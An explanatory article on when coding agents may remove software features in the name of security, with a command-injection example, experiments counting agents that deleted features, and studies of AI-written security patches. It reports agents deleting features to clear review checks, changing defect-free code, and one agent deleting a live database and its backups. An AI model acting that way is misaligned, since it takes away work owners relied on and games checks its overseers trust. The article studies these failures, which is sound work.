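# When a coding agent may remove functionality for safety reasons

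## What does it mean to remove functionality for safety?

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads, edits and runs software with little supervision. People now ask these agents to fix security problems, which an agent can do by repairing the feature that contains the problem or by removing the feature. Removal is sometimes the right fix, but at other times users lose something they needed when a smaller change would have protected them just as well.

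*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model proposes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file edit or a call to another service. The software around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Depending on the settings, a person confirms every step or none of them. GitHub, a code-hosting site, sells such an agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, users can assign it a bug or a security alert, and it explores the code in a temporary environment, makes changes, runs tests and, if the user wants, opens a pull request.

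A pull request is a proposed change, submitted with a description for review before it becomes part of the project. Its main part is the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and deletes. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that reviewers comment on the diff line by line while automated tests run on the new code, and that someone merges the change once the reviewers are satisfied and the tests pass. If an agent has deleted a feature, a reviewer can see the deleted lines in the diff, marked with minus signs.

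"Safety" here covers security holes, data loss, and harm to people. A security hole lets an attacker do things the software's makers never meant to allow. Data can also be lost without an attacker, as in the PocketOS incident of 2026. As Ji and colleagues recount it, an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups, harming car-rental businesses that relied on the system. Software can harm people when, for example, a dosage calculator confuses milligrams with micrograms.

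"Functionality" means anything a program does that its users or other programs can observe and rely on. An agent removes functionality when it eliminates it, narrows it, or turns it off by default, even if the agent deletes no code.

### The export example

Suppose a reporting tool lets users export a report as a PDF under a name they type in. The tool does this by building a line of text and handing it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands:

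```python
def export(report, name):
    run("make-pdf " + report.path + " " + name, shell=True)
```

This works for the name `sales.pdf`. But the shell runs whatever follows a semicolon as a new command, so a user who types `sales.pdf; rm -rf reports` gets a PDF and then deletes the `reports` folder. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this flaw OS command injection and rates its likelihood of exploitation as high. *Use subprocess securely*, a guide for programmers on the OpenStack cloud-software project, shows the same mistake in a function meant only to check whether a server responds.

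Here are four changes that an agent might propose. Diff A passes the name as a separate argument:

```diff
 def export(report, name):
-    run("make-pdf " + report.path + " " + name, shell=True)
+    run(["make-pdf", report.path, name])
```

The PDF program now receives the whole name without going through a shell. It treats the name as one piece of data, semicolon included, and at worst creates a file with an odd name. Export still works, and it now handles names with spaces, such as `Q3 sales.pdf`, which the shell used to split in two. OpenStack recommends this repair, but OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, warns that it doesn't prevent every attack, because some programs accept arguments that make them run further commands.

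Diff B keeps the shell and rejects unusual names:

```diff
 def export(report, name):
+    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9]+\.pdf", name):
+        raise ValueError("invalid file name")
     run("make-pdf " + report.path + " " + name, shell=True)
```

The crafted filename now produces an error, but so do `sales-2026.pdf` and `café.pdf`, which worked before. MITRE recommends strict lists of permitted characters as an extra layer of defence, but ranks them below proper quoting and escaping. In its example of the drawback, a program that sends email may have to accept semicolons in a subject line, and stripping them out changes the subject the user wrote.

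Diff C switches export off unless an administrator enables it:

```diff
 def export(report, name):
+    if not settings.get("export_enabled", False):
+        raise PermissionError("export is disabled")
     run("make-pdf " + report.path + " " + name, shell=True)
```

Export is now opt-in, meaning it stays off until a user or administrator turns it on. Before the change, the tool had an insecure default, a setting that leaves users exposed unless they change it. The faulty line of code is still there, so any administrator who enables export also restores the vulnerability.

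Diff D deletes export:

```diff
-def export(report, name):
-    run("make-pdf " + report.path + " " + name, shell=True)
```

An exploit test runs a known attack and passes when the attack fails. A test for the crafted name, run on the tool's default settings, passes after all four diffs, so the team can't use it to find out whether anyone can still export a report. A deletion check, which flags changes that remove a file or feature, adds some of the missing information. It should catch diff D, but a check that looks only for deleted files would miss even D if the function shared a file with other code.

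### When the shell is the feature

In a variation of the example, the tool also lets users enter their own command to run after each export, such as one that copies the PDF to an archive or sends it to a printer. MITRE treats this as a separate subtype of the same weakness, in which the input selects the whole command and not just an argument to a fixed program.

Diff A can't be used here because it separates the user's data from the command, and the user's text is now supposed to be the command. Splitting that text into arguments and running it without a shell would also break much of what people use the feature for. OpenSSF notes that pipes (which feed one program's output into another) and wildcards such as `*.txt` stop working. Offering such a feature is not a sign of carelessness. In *subprocess docs should emphasise convenience functions*, a discussion of Python's manual, Coghlan (2011)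 called the shell option "invaluable when you actually want to invoke the shell". GitHub's coding agent lets users attach custom shell commands to points in its run, and GitHub suggests security scanning as one use.

File Browser, an open-source program for managing files on a server through a web page, had roughly this problem. Its "hook runner" executes shell commands before or after events such as an upload or a rename, and a separate feature lets permitted users run commands directly. For the direct feature, the developers had tried something like diff B, a list of allowed commands for each user. NVD's *CVE-2025-52903*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, explains why that failed in versions before 2.33.10. Many ordinary tools can start other programs, so permission to run one of them amounted to permission to run nearly anything. For example, the file-search tool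 `find` has an option that executes a command on whatever it finds.

The project then made something like diff C. File Browser's *Command Execution* page states that both features have been off by default since version 2.33.8, in new and existing installations, because of "continuous and known security vulnerabilities". The features were still vulnerable when enabled. In April 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-35585* recorded that an attacker who can write files could put commands in a file's name and have the hook run them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35585* (2026) listed no available solution.

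That case involves two dangers. A crafted file name could alter a command that the administrator wrote in good faith, and careful quoting of the name might prevent this. The second danger is that anyone allowed to choose the command can do whatever the server's account can do. Quoting doesn't help with this, because the feature is meant to let people choose the command. An agent that fixes the quoting has done something useful but hasn't settled whether the feature should remain.

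### Hardening, removal and loss

Hardening is a change meant to make software harder to attack or less likely to cause harm. All four diffs fit this definition, including the deletion, so a pull request titled "Harden export" could contain any of them.

Diffs B, C and D are also removals: B narrows export, C turns it off by default and D deletes it. Diff A removes nothing for practical purposes, but by the broad definition it does remove a small piece of functionality. Some user may have discovered that typing `sales-$(date +%F).pdf` makes the shell fill in today's date, and this stops working after diff A. Whether that matters depends on the owner, the person or group responsible for the software and entitled to decide what it does. Capability loss is the loss of functionality that the owners wanted to keep. Hardly any owner would want to keep a date trick that depends on the security hole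 they're closing, but most would want to keep export.

A removal is justified if it addresses a real danger, has no adequate milder alternative, does less harm than it prevents, and is approved by someone with the authority to approve it. A removal made for safety is overcautious if it fails any of these conditions. In the original example, the danger is real, but diff A is an adequate milder alternative, so deleting export is overcautious however serious the bug was. With user-written commands, that alternative isn't available, so switching the feature off, or even deleting it, may be justified.

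Capability loss and overcaution don't always go together. An owner may approve the deletion of a feature they liked because they agree that it is too dangerous. That removal is justified, even though a real capability is lost. An agent that deletes an export function without asking anybody is being overcautious, even if it turns out that nobody wanted the function. The agent was lucky that nobody lost a feature they wanted, and a reviewer still has reason to object to the missing approval.

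### Two errors, and who pays for them

One possible error is to keep a dangerous feature. This mostly harms people who had no say in the decision. An attacker who gets in through the export function can read or alter data belonging to colleagues who have never exported anything. The owner can be harmed too, because the application runs the attacker's commands and, as MITRE notes, the malicious activity may appear to come from the application or its owner. These harms are easy to discount because they are uncertain and may come late or never.

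Deleting a needed feature is the opposite error, and it hurts the people who relied on the feature. Other programs may rely on it too. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts the removal of a function that outside code may call as a typical breaking change, one that disrupts existing uses of the software. Removal can also make users less safe, because some will refuse the update to keep a feature such as an export button and will go on running the vulnerable version.

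The person who asked the agent for the change may not suffer either harm. If a developer wants to clear a security alert by Friday, any of the four diffs will clear it, and the developer may not learn which one the agent chose until an accountant complains.

### Why "make this safe" doesn't settle it

Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. "Make this safe" leaves out at least the operation (repair, restrict, switch off or delete) and the scope (how much may be removed). To test how agents handle such gaps, they worded each of 69 kinds of routine maintenance task in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague, while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required.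 The result shows that agents tend to guess, but the tasks were ones like deleting old branches and rolling back releases, so it is only weak evidence of what agents would guess when dealing with a security hole.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) comes closer to the export case. Its agents were told to fix any problems in a pull request and to keep the change minimal. A run counts as "repaired" only if the defect is gone and the files that the pull request added still exist and contain code. If any of those files is gone, the run counts as "feature removed". When the largest model worked alone, 44 of its 125 runs ended in "feature removed". The planted defects were mostly breaches of project rules rather than holes that an attacker could use, but the instruction is ambiguous in the same way.

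Adding a reminder to write secure code helps less than one might expect. The generic reminder in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a benchmark of agent-written code, was to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities", which would fit any of the four diffs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) appended a better sentence to 450 tasks, requesting both the required functions and security. For three of the four models, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points, but most tasks stayed insecure. The reminder did little for flaws that depend on which data to withhold or which network destinations to refuse. Those are choices about what the program should do, and the reminder didn't specify them.

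Even when a security principle is named, a model may still have to choose how to apply it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, describes a model that validated a value before putting it into a web response header by checking that it was properly encoded text. The attack used line breaks, which are properly encoded text, so it passed the check. With the relevant principles in the prompt, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 points, but the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell by 1.1 points, because functionality could fall at the same time.

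In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) found similar losses after giving models detailed security requirements, and several of them are real examples of diff B. One application required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`, and another rejected a request that didn't declare its content type. The password rule is hard to call a mistake, because many owners would want it and the task never stated which passwords had to work. Farinha distinguishes failures of capability, where the model can't write the secure version, from failures of specification, where nobody told it what was required. The same distinction applies to the functionality that has to be preserved.

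For the export function, it would be enough to add that names with hyphens and accents must still work for every user and that nothing in a name may run as a command. Of the four diffs, only A meets both requirements. No added requirement would be enough for user-written commands, because legitimate users want the same power an attacker would want. In that case, an agent can either guess or escalate, which means stopping to ask a person with the authority to decide.

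## How often do coding agents delete instead of repair?

The rate depends on the defect, the wording of the instruction, and whether anything around the agent flags a deletion. In the most direct count so far, the largest of three models deleted a new feature in about a third of its runs and the smallest in about a tenth. Studies of security patches mostly count the broader category of patches that change how a program behaves. Two suggest that roughly two in five patches that stop an attack also break or alter something they shouldn't. A third study found almost no such patches.

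### Deletions on pull requests with planted defects

Wynter directly counted how often coding agents delete instead of repair, using 30 pull requests prepared for ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small, plausible feature. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as a ban on importing web-interface code into a module that handles data, or a requirement that every new command have a test. A few were ordinary mistakes, such as renaming a function without updating the code that calls it. Three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, from smallest to largest) worked on every pull request five times through the coding agent Claude Code, with nobody available to answer questions.

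Working alone on the defective pull requests, Haiku removed the feature in 13 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Fable in 44. Fable got rid of the defects in 100 runs, but only 56 of those were repairs. Sonnet got rid of them in 90 runs and repaired 59. Fable therefore ranks first if removals count as fixes, even though Sonnet made more repairs.

Fable removed features more often for some kinds of defect than for others. When a pull request broke an architecture rule, Fable removed the feature in 24 of 45 runs and repaired it in 13. When the mistake was visible in the code itself, it repaired 14 of 15. The overall rate of 44 removals in 125 runs therefore depends on Wynter's selection of defects as much as on Fable's behavior. That rate also leaves out some deletions, because a run counts as "not repaired" if the agent deleted one file but left a defect in another.

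The agents usually changed the code even in the clean pull requests, which had no defects to fix. Haiku edited it in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited it in 20 and removed the feature in the remaining 5. Wynter suggests that when agents are told to review a change and fix any problems, they infer that problems exist. That seems plausible, and it matters for security work, where people often ask an agent to review code because they already suspect it.

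### What a deletion check changes

In another setup, the agents received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that Wynter had configured with each project's rules. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no code. The checker also reported when an agent had deleted a file that the pull request added. If findings remained, the agent could make a second attempt. Wynter then repeated the experiment with only the deletion check turned off, which makes this the best-controlled comparison in the study. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which each model removed the feature.

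| Model | Working alone | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Better information about the defect didn't reliably prevent deletion. Findings without the deletion check cut Fable's removals by more than half but barely changed Sonnet's, and Haiku deleted more often than it had alone. Perhaps agents use a finding that names the faulty file to choose which file to delete, though the experiment can't confirm this.

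Turning the check on cut removals to nearly zero. The defect still disappeared in 100% of Fable's runs, and Sonnet's share fell only from 97% to 96%. So when the check flagged a deletion, the agents mostly fixed the defect and kept the feature. In these tasks, at least, they had often been deleting features they could have repaired.

That conclusion is weaker for Fable than it looks. The agents had no compiler, and nine of Fable's rewrites in one project did not compile. When Wynter counted only repairs that compiled and kept the feature, the check raised Fable's repair rate by 8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 25 pull requests. The gains for Haiku (15 points) and Sonnet (21 points) remained. The check also raised the cost of each change by 13% to 42%, because agents more often needed a second attempt.

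Nine runs ended with the feature removed despite the check. In six, the checker reported the deletion, but the agent still didn't restore the file. In two, the checker failed to report it, for reasons Wynter is still investigating. In the last, Haiku deleted all the code in the file but left the empty file in place, which the check doesn't cover.

Wynter found a larger gap by inspecting the 851 runs that the automatic scorer had passed as repaired, including some from a separate comparison with GitHub's code reviewer. In 21 Python repairs, the agents had removed the behaviour but left the file in place. All 21 came from two pull requests in which a validator, a piece of code that rejects malformed data, relied on a part of the program that the project's rules put off limits. The agents deleted the validator, and nothing else took over its job. Because the file still contained code, neither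 the scorer nor the deletion check flagged the loss. The check was on in eight of the 21 cases.

Such a check could miss Diff D in the same way. Validators often exist to keep bad data out, so an agent that deletes one to satisfy a rule about code structure may make the program less secure. Wynter recommends extending the check from files to functions and validators.

Wynter's earlier study had a stricter safeguard. It used the same checker on 33 changes with an older Sonnet model, and agents repaired between 91% and 100% of them. Agents needed a person's approval to delete a file, which they couldn't get in an unattended run, so they had to repair the code. Wynter thinks this may explain part of the difference between the two studies but didn't test that explanation on the pull requests the studies share.

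### How far these counts carry over

Wynter's employer, CodeAssure Labs, develops the checker. Wynter wrote the defects and the scoring rules before running any agent, kept the checker out of the scoring, and published the outcome of every run. Outsiders can therefore recheck the statistics, but they can see the agents' changes only under a confidentiality agreement, so they can't easily check whether a run marked as a removal was one. Because the company sells the checker, it has an obvious interest in the checker looking effective, but it also gains if agents look careless without the checker.

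The study covers one family of models and one agent. The planted defect closest to a security hole was probably a violation of one project's ban on "unsafe" code, a mode of the Rust language that switches off some protections against memory errors.

The features were also new. None of the pull requests had been merged, so no user relied on the code that the agents deleted. Deleting it let down the person who wanted the feature but didn't break anyone's existing work. With an export button that has been in use for years, there is far more evidence that someone wants it, because other code calls it, the manual describes it and tests exercise it. This evidence might restrain an agent, or the agent might delete the callers and the tests along with the button. Wynter's experiment didn't test established features, so it would be a mistake to quote 44 in 125 as the rate at which agents delete vulnerable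 features in general.

### The shortest route to "no defect remains"

Wynter calls deletion "the shortest route to a clean review". When an agent is told to fix any problems, the goal is for those problems to be gone. Deleting the file achieves that whatever the defect was, because a deleted file contains no forbidden import or command injection.

Repair takes more steps than deletion. Deleting the validator takes a few lines and satisfies the rule at once. To repair the violation, an agent has to work out what the validator protects, find a part of the program where the rules allow it, move it there, and make sure something still calls it. Each step can go wrong, and a clumsy attempt may introduce a new violation.

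In ordinary development, deleting a function makes tests fail and breaks the code that calls it, which discourages deletion. A new feature has few callers and few tests, and the agents in this experiment couldn't run tests anyway. This removed the usual deterrent to deletion and made rewriting riskier, because an agent couldn't check whether its new version worked.

The comparison with the deletion check on and off supports this explanation. Wynter kept the defects, models and instructions the same and changed only whether deletion would produce a complaint. With the check on, most of the deletions disappeared. This doesn't explain why the largest model deleted the most when working alone. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may also be more willing to take large actions, but didn't test this.

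Automatic repair tools were deleting functionality instead of fixing it long before language models. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined three systems that generated many candidate changes to a faulty program and kept those that passed its tests. Most of the reported patches were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality, which can pass the tests if they don't require that functionality. To expose this weakness, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only delete, and it did at least as well as the other three.

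### Security patches that change behaviour

The largest set of patches for real security holes comes from Off-by-1 Labs, a research group at the password-manager company 1Password. The group published its study in August 2026 and revised its account in October. It chose six serious vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each needed changes in several places. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced 6,480 patches. The models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training, because all six vulnerabilities had become public between late March and mid-May. The group set aside 400 patches in which the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

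1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports these outcomes for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the hole and left other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Closed the hole but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the hole open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

About 44% of the patches that fixed the vulnerability without introducing another changed something they shouldn't have. This figure isn't a deletion rate, because there is no separate count of patches that removed a feature or switched it off. 1Password's examples include patches that rejected valid input as well as malicious input, as diff B did with `café.pdf`, but also patches that replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones, which tends to let more through.

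Patches that kept the feature could also be poor. In more than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability, the model blocked the path to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and so runs code. Both models often altered selected characters in the input before it reached the component. A sound fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one. According to the summary page from 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, only 17% of all the patches were robust fixes. An owner who rejects a removal in favour of a patch that preserves the feature may therefore get one that a slightly different attack can bypass.

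### Who graded the patches

The split between clean fixes and fixes that changed behaviour depends on how the patches were graded. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had each patch graded by the model that wrote it, in a fresh session, and by the other model. The graders used the maintainers' official fix as the baseline for a complete and correct repair. The published percentages average the two models' grades because the models differed systematically in how they judged their own work.

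The models under test also did the grading. The harshest published critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), argues that this grader missed most of the defects it was built to catch. The evidence comes from the paper's own later sections and concerns the kernel vulnerability known as Copy Fail. The maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in their next change. According to flyingpenguin, 248 of the 783 patches for Copy Fail contained the same error, and the grader caught 24.

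The grader's nine-in-ten miss rate covers one unusual defect in one of the six vulnerabilities. The official fix used as the answer key contained the same error, so patches that reproduced it matched the key. We can infer little from this rate about how often the grader missed defects that weren't in the key. In the post's second example, from Chrome, about four in ten of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the grader passed many of these as clean. The two examples show serious failures on two of the six vulnerabilities, but they don't establish that the grader missed most defects overall.

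Both errors made the patches look better than they were. If the grader had scored all 224 missed kernel patches as clean fixes, correcting those scores would lower the clean rate from 26.0% to about 22%, a meaningful drop but not enough to reverse the finding.

A stronger reason to doubt the 20.1% is that, according to the same post, the automatic grade matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The scale had five outcomes, so some mismatches may be between two kinds of failure, which wouldn't affect the clean rate. But whether a patch has "wrongly" changed a program's behaviour is hard to judge, and 1Password itself says the distinction between a robust fix and a behaviour-changing one is often subtle. The 20.1% is best read as a sign that the problem is common.

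Other critics think the study was too hard on the models. A later review by the security firm Trail of Bits found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test, according to Wheeler's OpenSSF guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Off-by-1 Labs had deliberately varied the accuracy of its prompts to imitate developers who misdiagnose a bug. The clean rate rose to 31% with carefully checked guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance. In its October account, the group accepts that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the study left out newer models with stronger security skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

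Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack supplied with the vulnerability. That is an upper limit on success and, like the exploit test in the export example, it can't show whether functionality was lost. The firm also had a stake in the argument. It was OpenAI's partner in a patching programme whose patches the paper criticises, and it was the most recent former employer of all the paper's authors, according to Hussain (2026) in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. Hussain also criticises the paper for arithmetic slips and for neglecting earlier research. These are reasons to trust it less in general, but they don't help establish whether 20.1% is too high or too low.

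### Does stopping an attack cost functionality?

Tests can check some of what the graders had to judge by reading. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five repair tools, each paired with four models, on 41 vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through a language model built into the software, for instance by getting the model to write a harmful database query. A patch succeeded only if the program still built, several variants of the attack failed, and legitimate uses still worked. Ma and colleagues checked legitimate uses with tests that passed both before and after the developers' own fix, so a patch that fails one of them has broken something the developers managed to keep. These failures are therefore a fairly direct measure of capability loss.

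Depending on the tool, between 11.3% and 24.8% of the failed attempts blocked the attacks but broke legitimate use. These percentages understate the problem somewhat, because the failed attempts include those in which the tool produced no usable patch. Across all five tools, 201 of 772 attempts succeeded, and another 120 stopped the attacks but broke legitimate use. So about 37% of the patches that stopped the attacks broke something legitimate. That is close to the 44% from Off-by-1 Labs, but the agreement may be partly luck, since the two studies used different software, models and ways of judging.

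One of the failures involved LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, which let a model write database queries and ran them directly. An attacker could get the model to write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command, which creates files on the server. The agent's patch rejected any query containing a dangerous keyword, including harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The developers instead used a database feature that blocks the dangerous action itself, whatever words the query contains, and still allows ordinary reads.

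Agents more often made the opposite mistake, keeping legitimate uses working but leaving some form of the attack open. This happened in 27.1% to 44.4% of the failed attempts, a total of 219 patches, compared with 120 that broke something. If developers respond to overcautious patches by telling agents to preserve functionality at all costs, they will likely get more of these incomplete fixes.

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) concludes that security and functionality don't trade off, which seems to contradict all this. Al-Maamari asked one of Google's Gemini Flash models for five patches to each of 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs and evaluated 319 of the patches. Their security and functionality scores had a correlation of +0.267, which Al-Maamari reports as not statistically significant.

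The significance test looks wrong, because a correlation of that size would normally be significant with 319 patches, and even with 64 vulnerabilities. But the correlation is positive, so the error doesn't hide a trade-off between security and functionality. If anything, patches that did well on security also did better on functionality, partly because 42 of the patches didn't compile and so couldn't pass either kind of test.

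Of the 80 patches that stopped the attack, 79 passed every test, which is a favourable result. This group is more relevant than a correlation across all patches, because most patches never stopped the attack and so can't show how much functionality is lost by stopping it. Four of the unsuccessful patches removed too much functionality and still failed to fix the vulnerability.

One in 80 is far lower than 37%, probably in large part because of the set-up. The prompt told the model to preserve all original functionality and keep the structure of the code. The model returned a corrected version of the code and had no shell in which to delete files. The tests may matter too. Al-Maamari relied on the test suites that came with the Java programs, while Ma and colleagues added tests aimed at the feature under repair. A suite that never exports a report called `café.pdf` won't detect that this export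 has stopped working. Even so, the 79 good patches show that it is often possible to fix a vulnerability without losing functionality, so an agent that does lose functionality should have to explain why.

### Agents and human developers

No human developers attempted the same tasks in these experiments, so the results don't show whether agents delete more readily than people would. Human fixes are also an imperfect standard. For example, the kernel maintainers' first repair of Copy Fail was defective.

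The nearest comparison is a study of everyday development. Ferdous and colleagues looked for breaking changes in pull requests to popular open-source Python projects, 4,798 by agents and 1,026 by people. Their tool flagged a potential breaking change in 11.3% of the agents' pull requests and 21.18% of the human ones. But people's pull requests touched about 36 relevant files on average, against 5 for agents, and a larger change has more chances to break something. Counting by file is fairer, and agents still had a lower rate, with potential breaking changes in 3.45% of file changes against 7.40% for people.

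The type of work changes the picture:

| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Adding features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Fixing bugs | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Restructuring code | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Security repairs presumably fall mostly under bug fixing, where agents broke things half as often as people did. But some hardening, such as clearing out old code or replacing a risky component, is more like restructuring or upkeep, where the agents did worse. The agents' confidence scores did little to identify the bad changes. Almost all were between 8 and 10, and the rate of potential breaking changes was 3.94% at a score of 8 and 3.16% at 10.

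These figures are only a rough measure of deletion. The tool counts renamed functions and new required parameters as well as removed functions, and it can't detect whether anyone used the code. It also can't distinguish careless removals from ones the owner asked for. Requested removals may be one reason the human rate is so high, since a project's maintainers are often entitled to decide what to remove.

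## What makes a removal justified?

A removal made for safety should have good answers to five questions:

1. Is there a realistic route from the feature to harm?
2. Does the removal close that route, or does it move the danger elsewhere?
3. Would a milder change do?
4. Is what users lose smaller than the harm avoided?
5. Can the owner undo the removal?

The first four are about whether the removal is worth making. The fifth affects how sure the owner needs to be about the others, because a mistaken removal does less harm if the owner can put the feature back the next week.

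### Why these questions

A route to harm needs a person who can reach the feature, something that person can make it do, and damage that follows. In the export example, anyone who can type a file name can make the server delete its reports. If an agent didn't have to identify a route, it could justify deleting nearly anything, since nearly any code might contain an undiscovered bug. Reporting that a function calls the shell isn't enough, because there may be no route if the program gives the shell a fixed command that no user can influence.

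To justify a removal, an agent should only need to name the attacker, the input and the damage precisely enough that a reviewer could dispute the claim. Requiring a working attack would be too strict, because writing one can take longer than fixing the flaw, and users stay exposed in the meantime.

The second question matters because people still need to do whatever the feature did. Accountants who can no longer export a PDF may write their own script with the same faulty line in it, or upload confidential reports to a conversion website. A removal can also leave the vulnerable code reachable. If an agent deletes the export button but not the function it calls, an attacker may still be able to send requests to that function.

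A change milder than removal is adequate if it reduces the risk to a level the owner can accept. If it had to eliminate the risk, deletion would always be the better choice. But milder changes often protect less than they seem to. File Browser's lists of permitted commands turned out to permit nearly anything, and only 17% of the patches in 1Password's study were robust. Someone should test the milder version by attacking it before the owner relies on it.

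Removing a feature can do more harm than the danger it prevents, even when the danger is real and no milder remedy exists. For example, a flaw in an export feature might let logged-in colleagues see the titles of each other's reports, but that hardly justifies taking export away from a whole finance department.

Deleted code is usually easy to restore from version control, but deleted data may be gone for good, and customers who have moved to another product may not come back. An irreversible removal can still be right, as when a company destroys location data it should never have collected, but it needs stronger evidence.

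### Adding up the costs

The fourth question lends itself to arithmetic. For each option, add three amounts:

cost of an option = (remaining chance of harm × size of the harm) + value lost to users + cost of the change

The best option is the one with the lowest total cost. The figures below are invented and cover one year. A successful attack would cost the people affected $200,000, and the export function saves its users work worth $30,000.

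| Option | Remaining risk × harm | Value lost | Cost of change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 20% × $200,000 = $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Repair (diff A) | 1% × $200,000 = $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Opt-in (diff C) | 4% × $200,000 = $8,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Delete (diff D) | $0 | $30,000 | $500 | $30,500 |

Opt-in leaves a 4% risk because some administrators will turn export back on, which also restores the flaw. The $6,000 is the loss to users whose administrators leave it off. Repair is the best option by a wide margin, and would still be better than opt-in if it left a 6% risk instead of 1%.

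If the feature is instead the user-written command, which has no adequate repair, and the other figures stay the same, opt-in is the better choice, at about half the cost of deletion. This result depends on the size of the harm. If an attack would cost $1 million, opt-in would cost $47,000, and deletion would be better because it would still cost $30,500.

If nobody uses the feature, deleting it loses no value. Making it opt-in also becomes safer, because hardly anyone will turn it on. Opt-in then costs $3,000, with a remaining risk of 1%. Repair, where possible, still costs $4,000, so deletion is cheapest at $500.

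Owners rarely know the chance of an attack, so the totals look more exact than they are. Calculating them still helps owners find out which guess determines the best choice. A $2,000 repair is clearly better than deleting something worth $30,000, even without a precise attack probability. The choice between opt-in and deletion is much more sensitive to the guesses.

A more serious problem is that a total doesn't show who bears the losses. The accountants lose the export button, while the attack may harm colleagues who never used the button. If the software can injure people, as a dosage calculator can, it seems wrong to trade injuries against convenience at a fixed rate. The owner could first rule out every option that leaves too high a risk of injury, then compare the losses under the remaining options.

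### When usage is unknown

Owners often don't know whether anyone uses a feature. Suppose again that the feature is the user-written command, and that it is either worth $30,000 a year to somebody or not used at all. Deletion costs $500 if the command is unused and $30,500 if it is used. Opt-in costs $3,000 if it is unused and $15,000 if it is used. Deletion is cheaper on average if the chance of use is 10% ($3,500 against $4,200), but opt-in is cheaper if the chance is 20% ($5,400 against $6,500). The average costs are equal at about 14%, and few owners could estimate the chance of use that closely.

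Removal is much easier to justify when the owner can undo it. Suppose users complain, and after two months the owner restores the feature as opt-in. A mistaken deletion then costs about $18,000 instead of $30,500, and deletion is the better choice until the chance of use reaches about 44%. The lower cost depends on users noticing the loss, knowing whom to tell, and getting an answer.

Security standards generally favour removing what nobody needs. Under the "Least Functionality" control (CM-7) in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, organisations should configure their systems to provide only the capabilities essential to their mission, and prohibit or restrict functions, ports, protocols, software and services that they don't need. The reasoning is that an unused function doesn't benefit its owner, but an attacker can still use it, and anyone is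 unlikely to notice if it misbehaves. The owner therefore doesn't need to know of a specific flaw to justify removing it. For example, if an attack would cost an invented $200,000, a 1% risk of one has an expected cost of $2,000, so it makes sense to spend $500 on deleting the unused feature that creates the risk.

This is a good argument, but CM-7 gives an agent less licence to delete code than it may appear to. The organisation has to say which capabilities are essential, and an agent can't work that out from the code alone. The control also concerns systems an organisation runs, where it can ask its users and switch a function off without changing the source. A project that deletes code from published software is making the decision for users it doesn't know.

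The main objection to deleting on these grounds is that an absence of known users is weak evidence that there are none. People rarely write to a project about a feature that works. Silence is stronger evidence when a user would have been more likely to speak up. Suppose the owner initially sees a 20% chance that someone uses the feature. If a short notice would have drawn a reply from a user only 25% of the time, silence lowers that chance to about 16%, which still favours opt-in in the example. If a longer and better-publicised notice would have drawn a reply 90% of the time, silence lowers it to about 2%, which favours deletion.

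An owner can often check whether a function is in use instead of waiting for complaints. Server logs may show how many exports people ran last month, and a search of the code will find other functions that call the export function. An agent with access can check both in minutes.

### Linux's old network drivers

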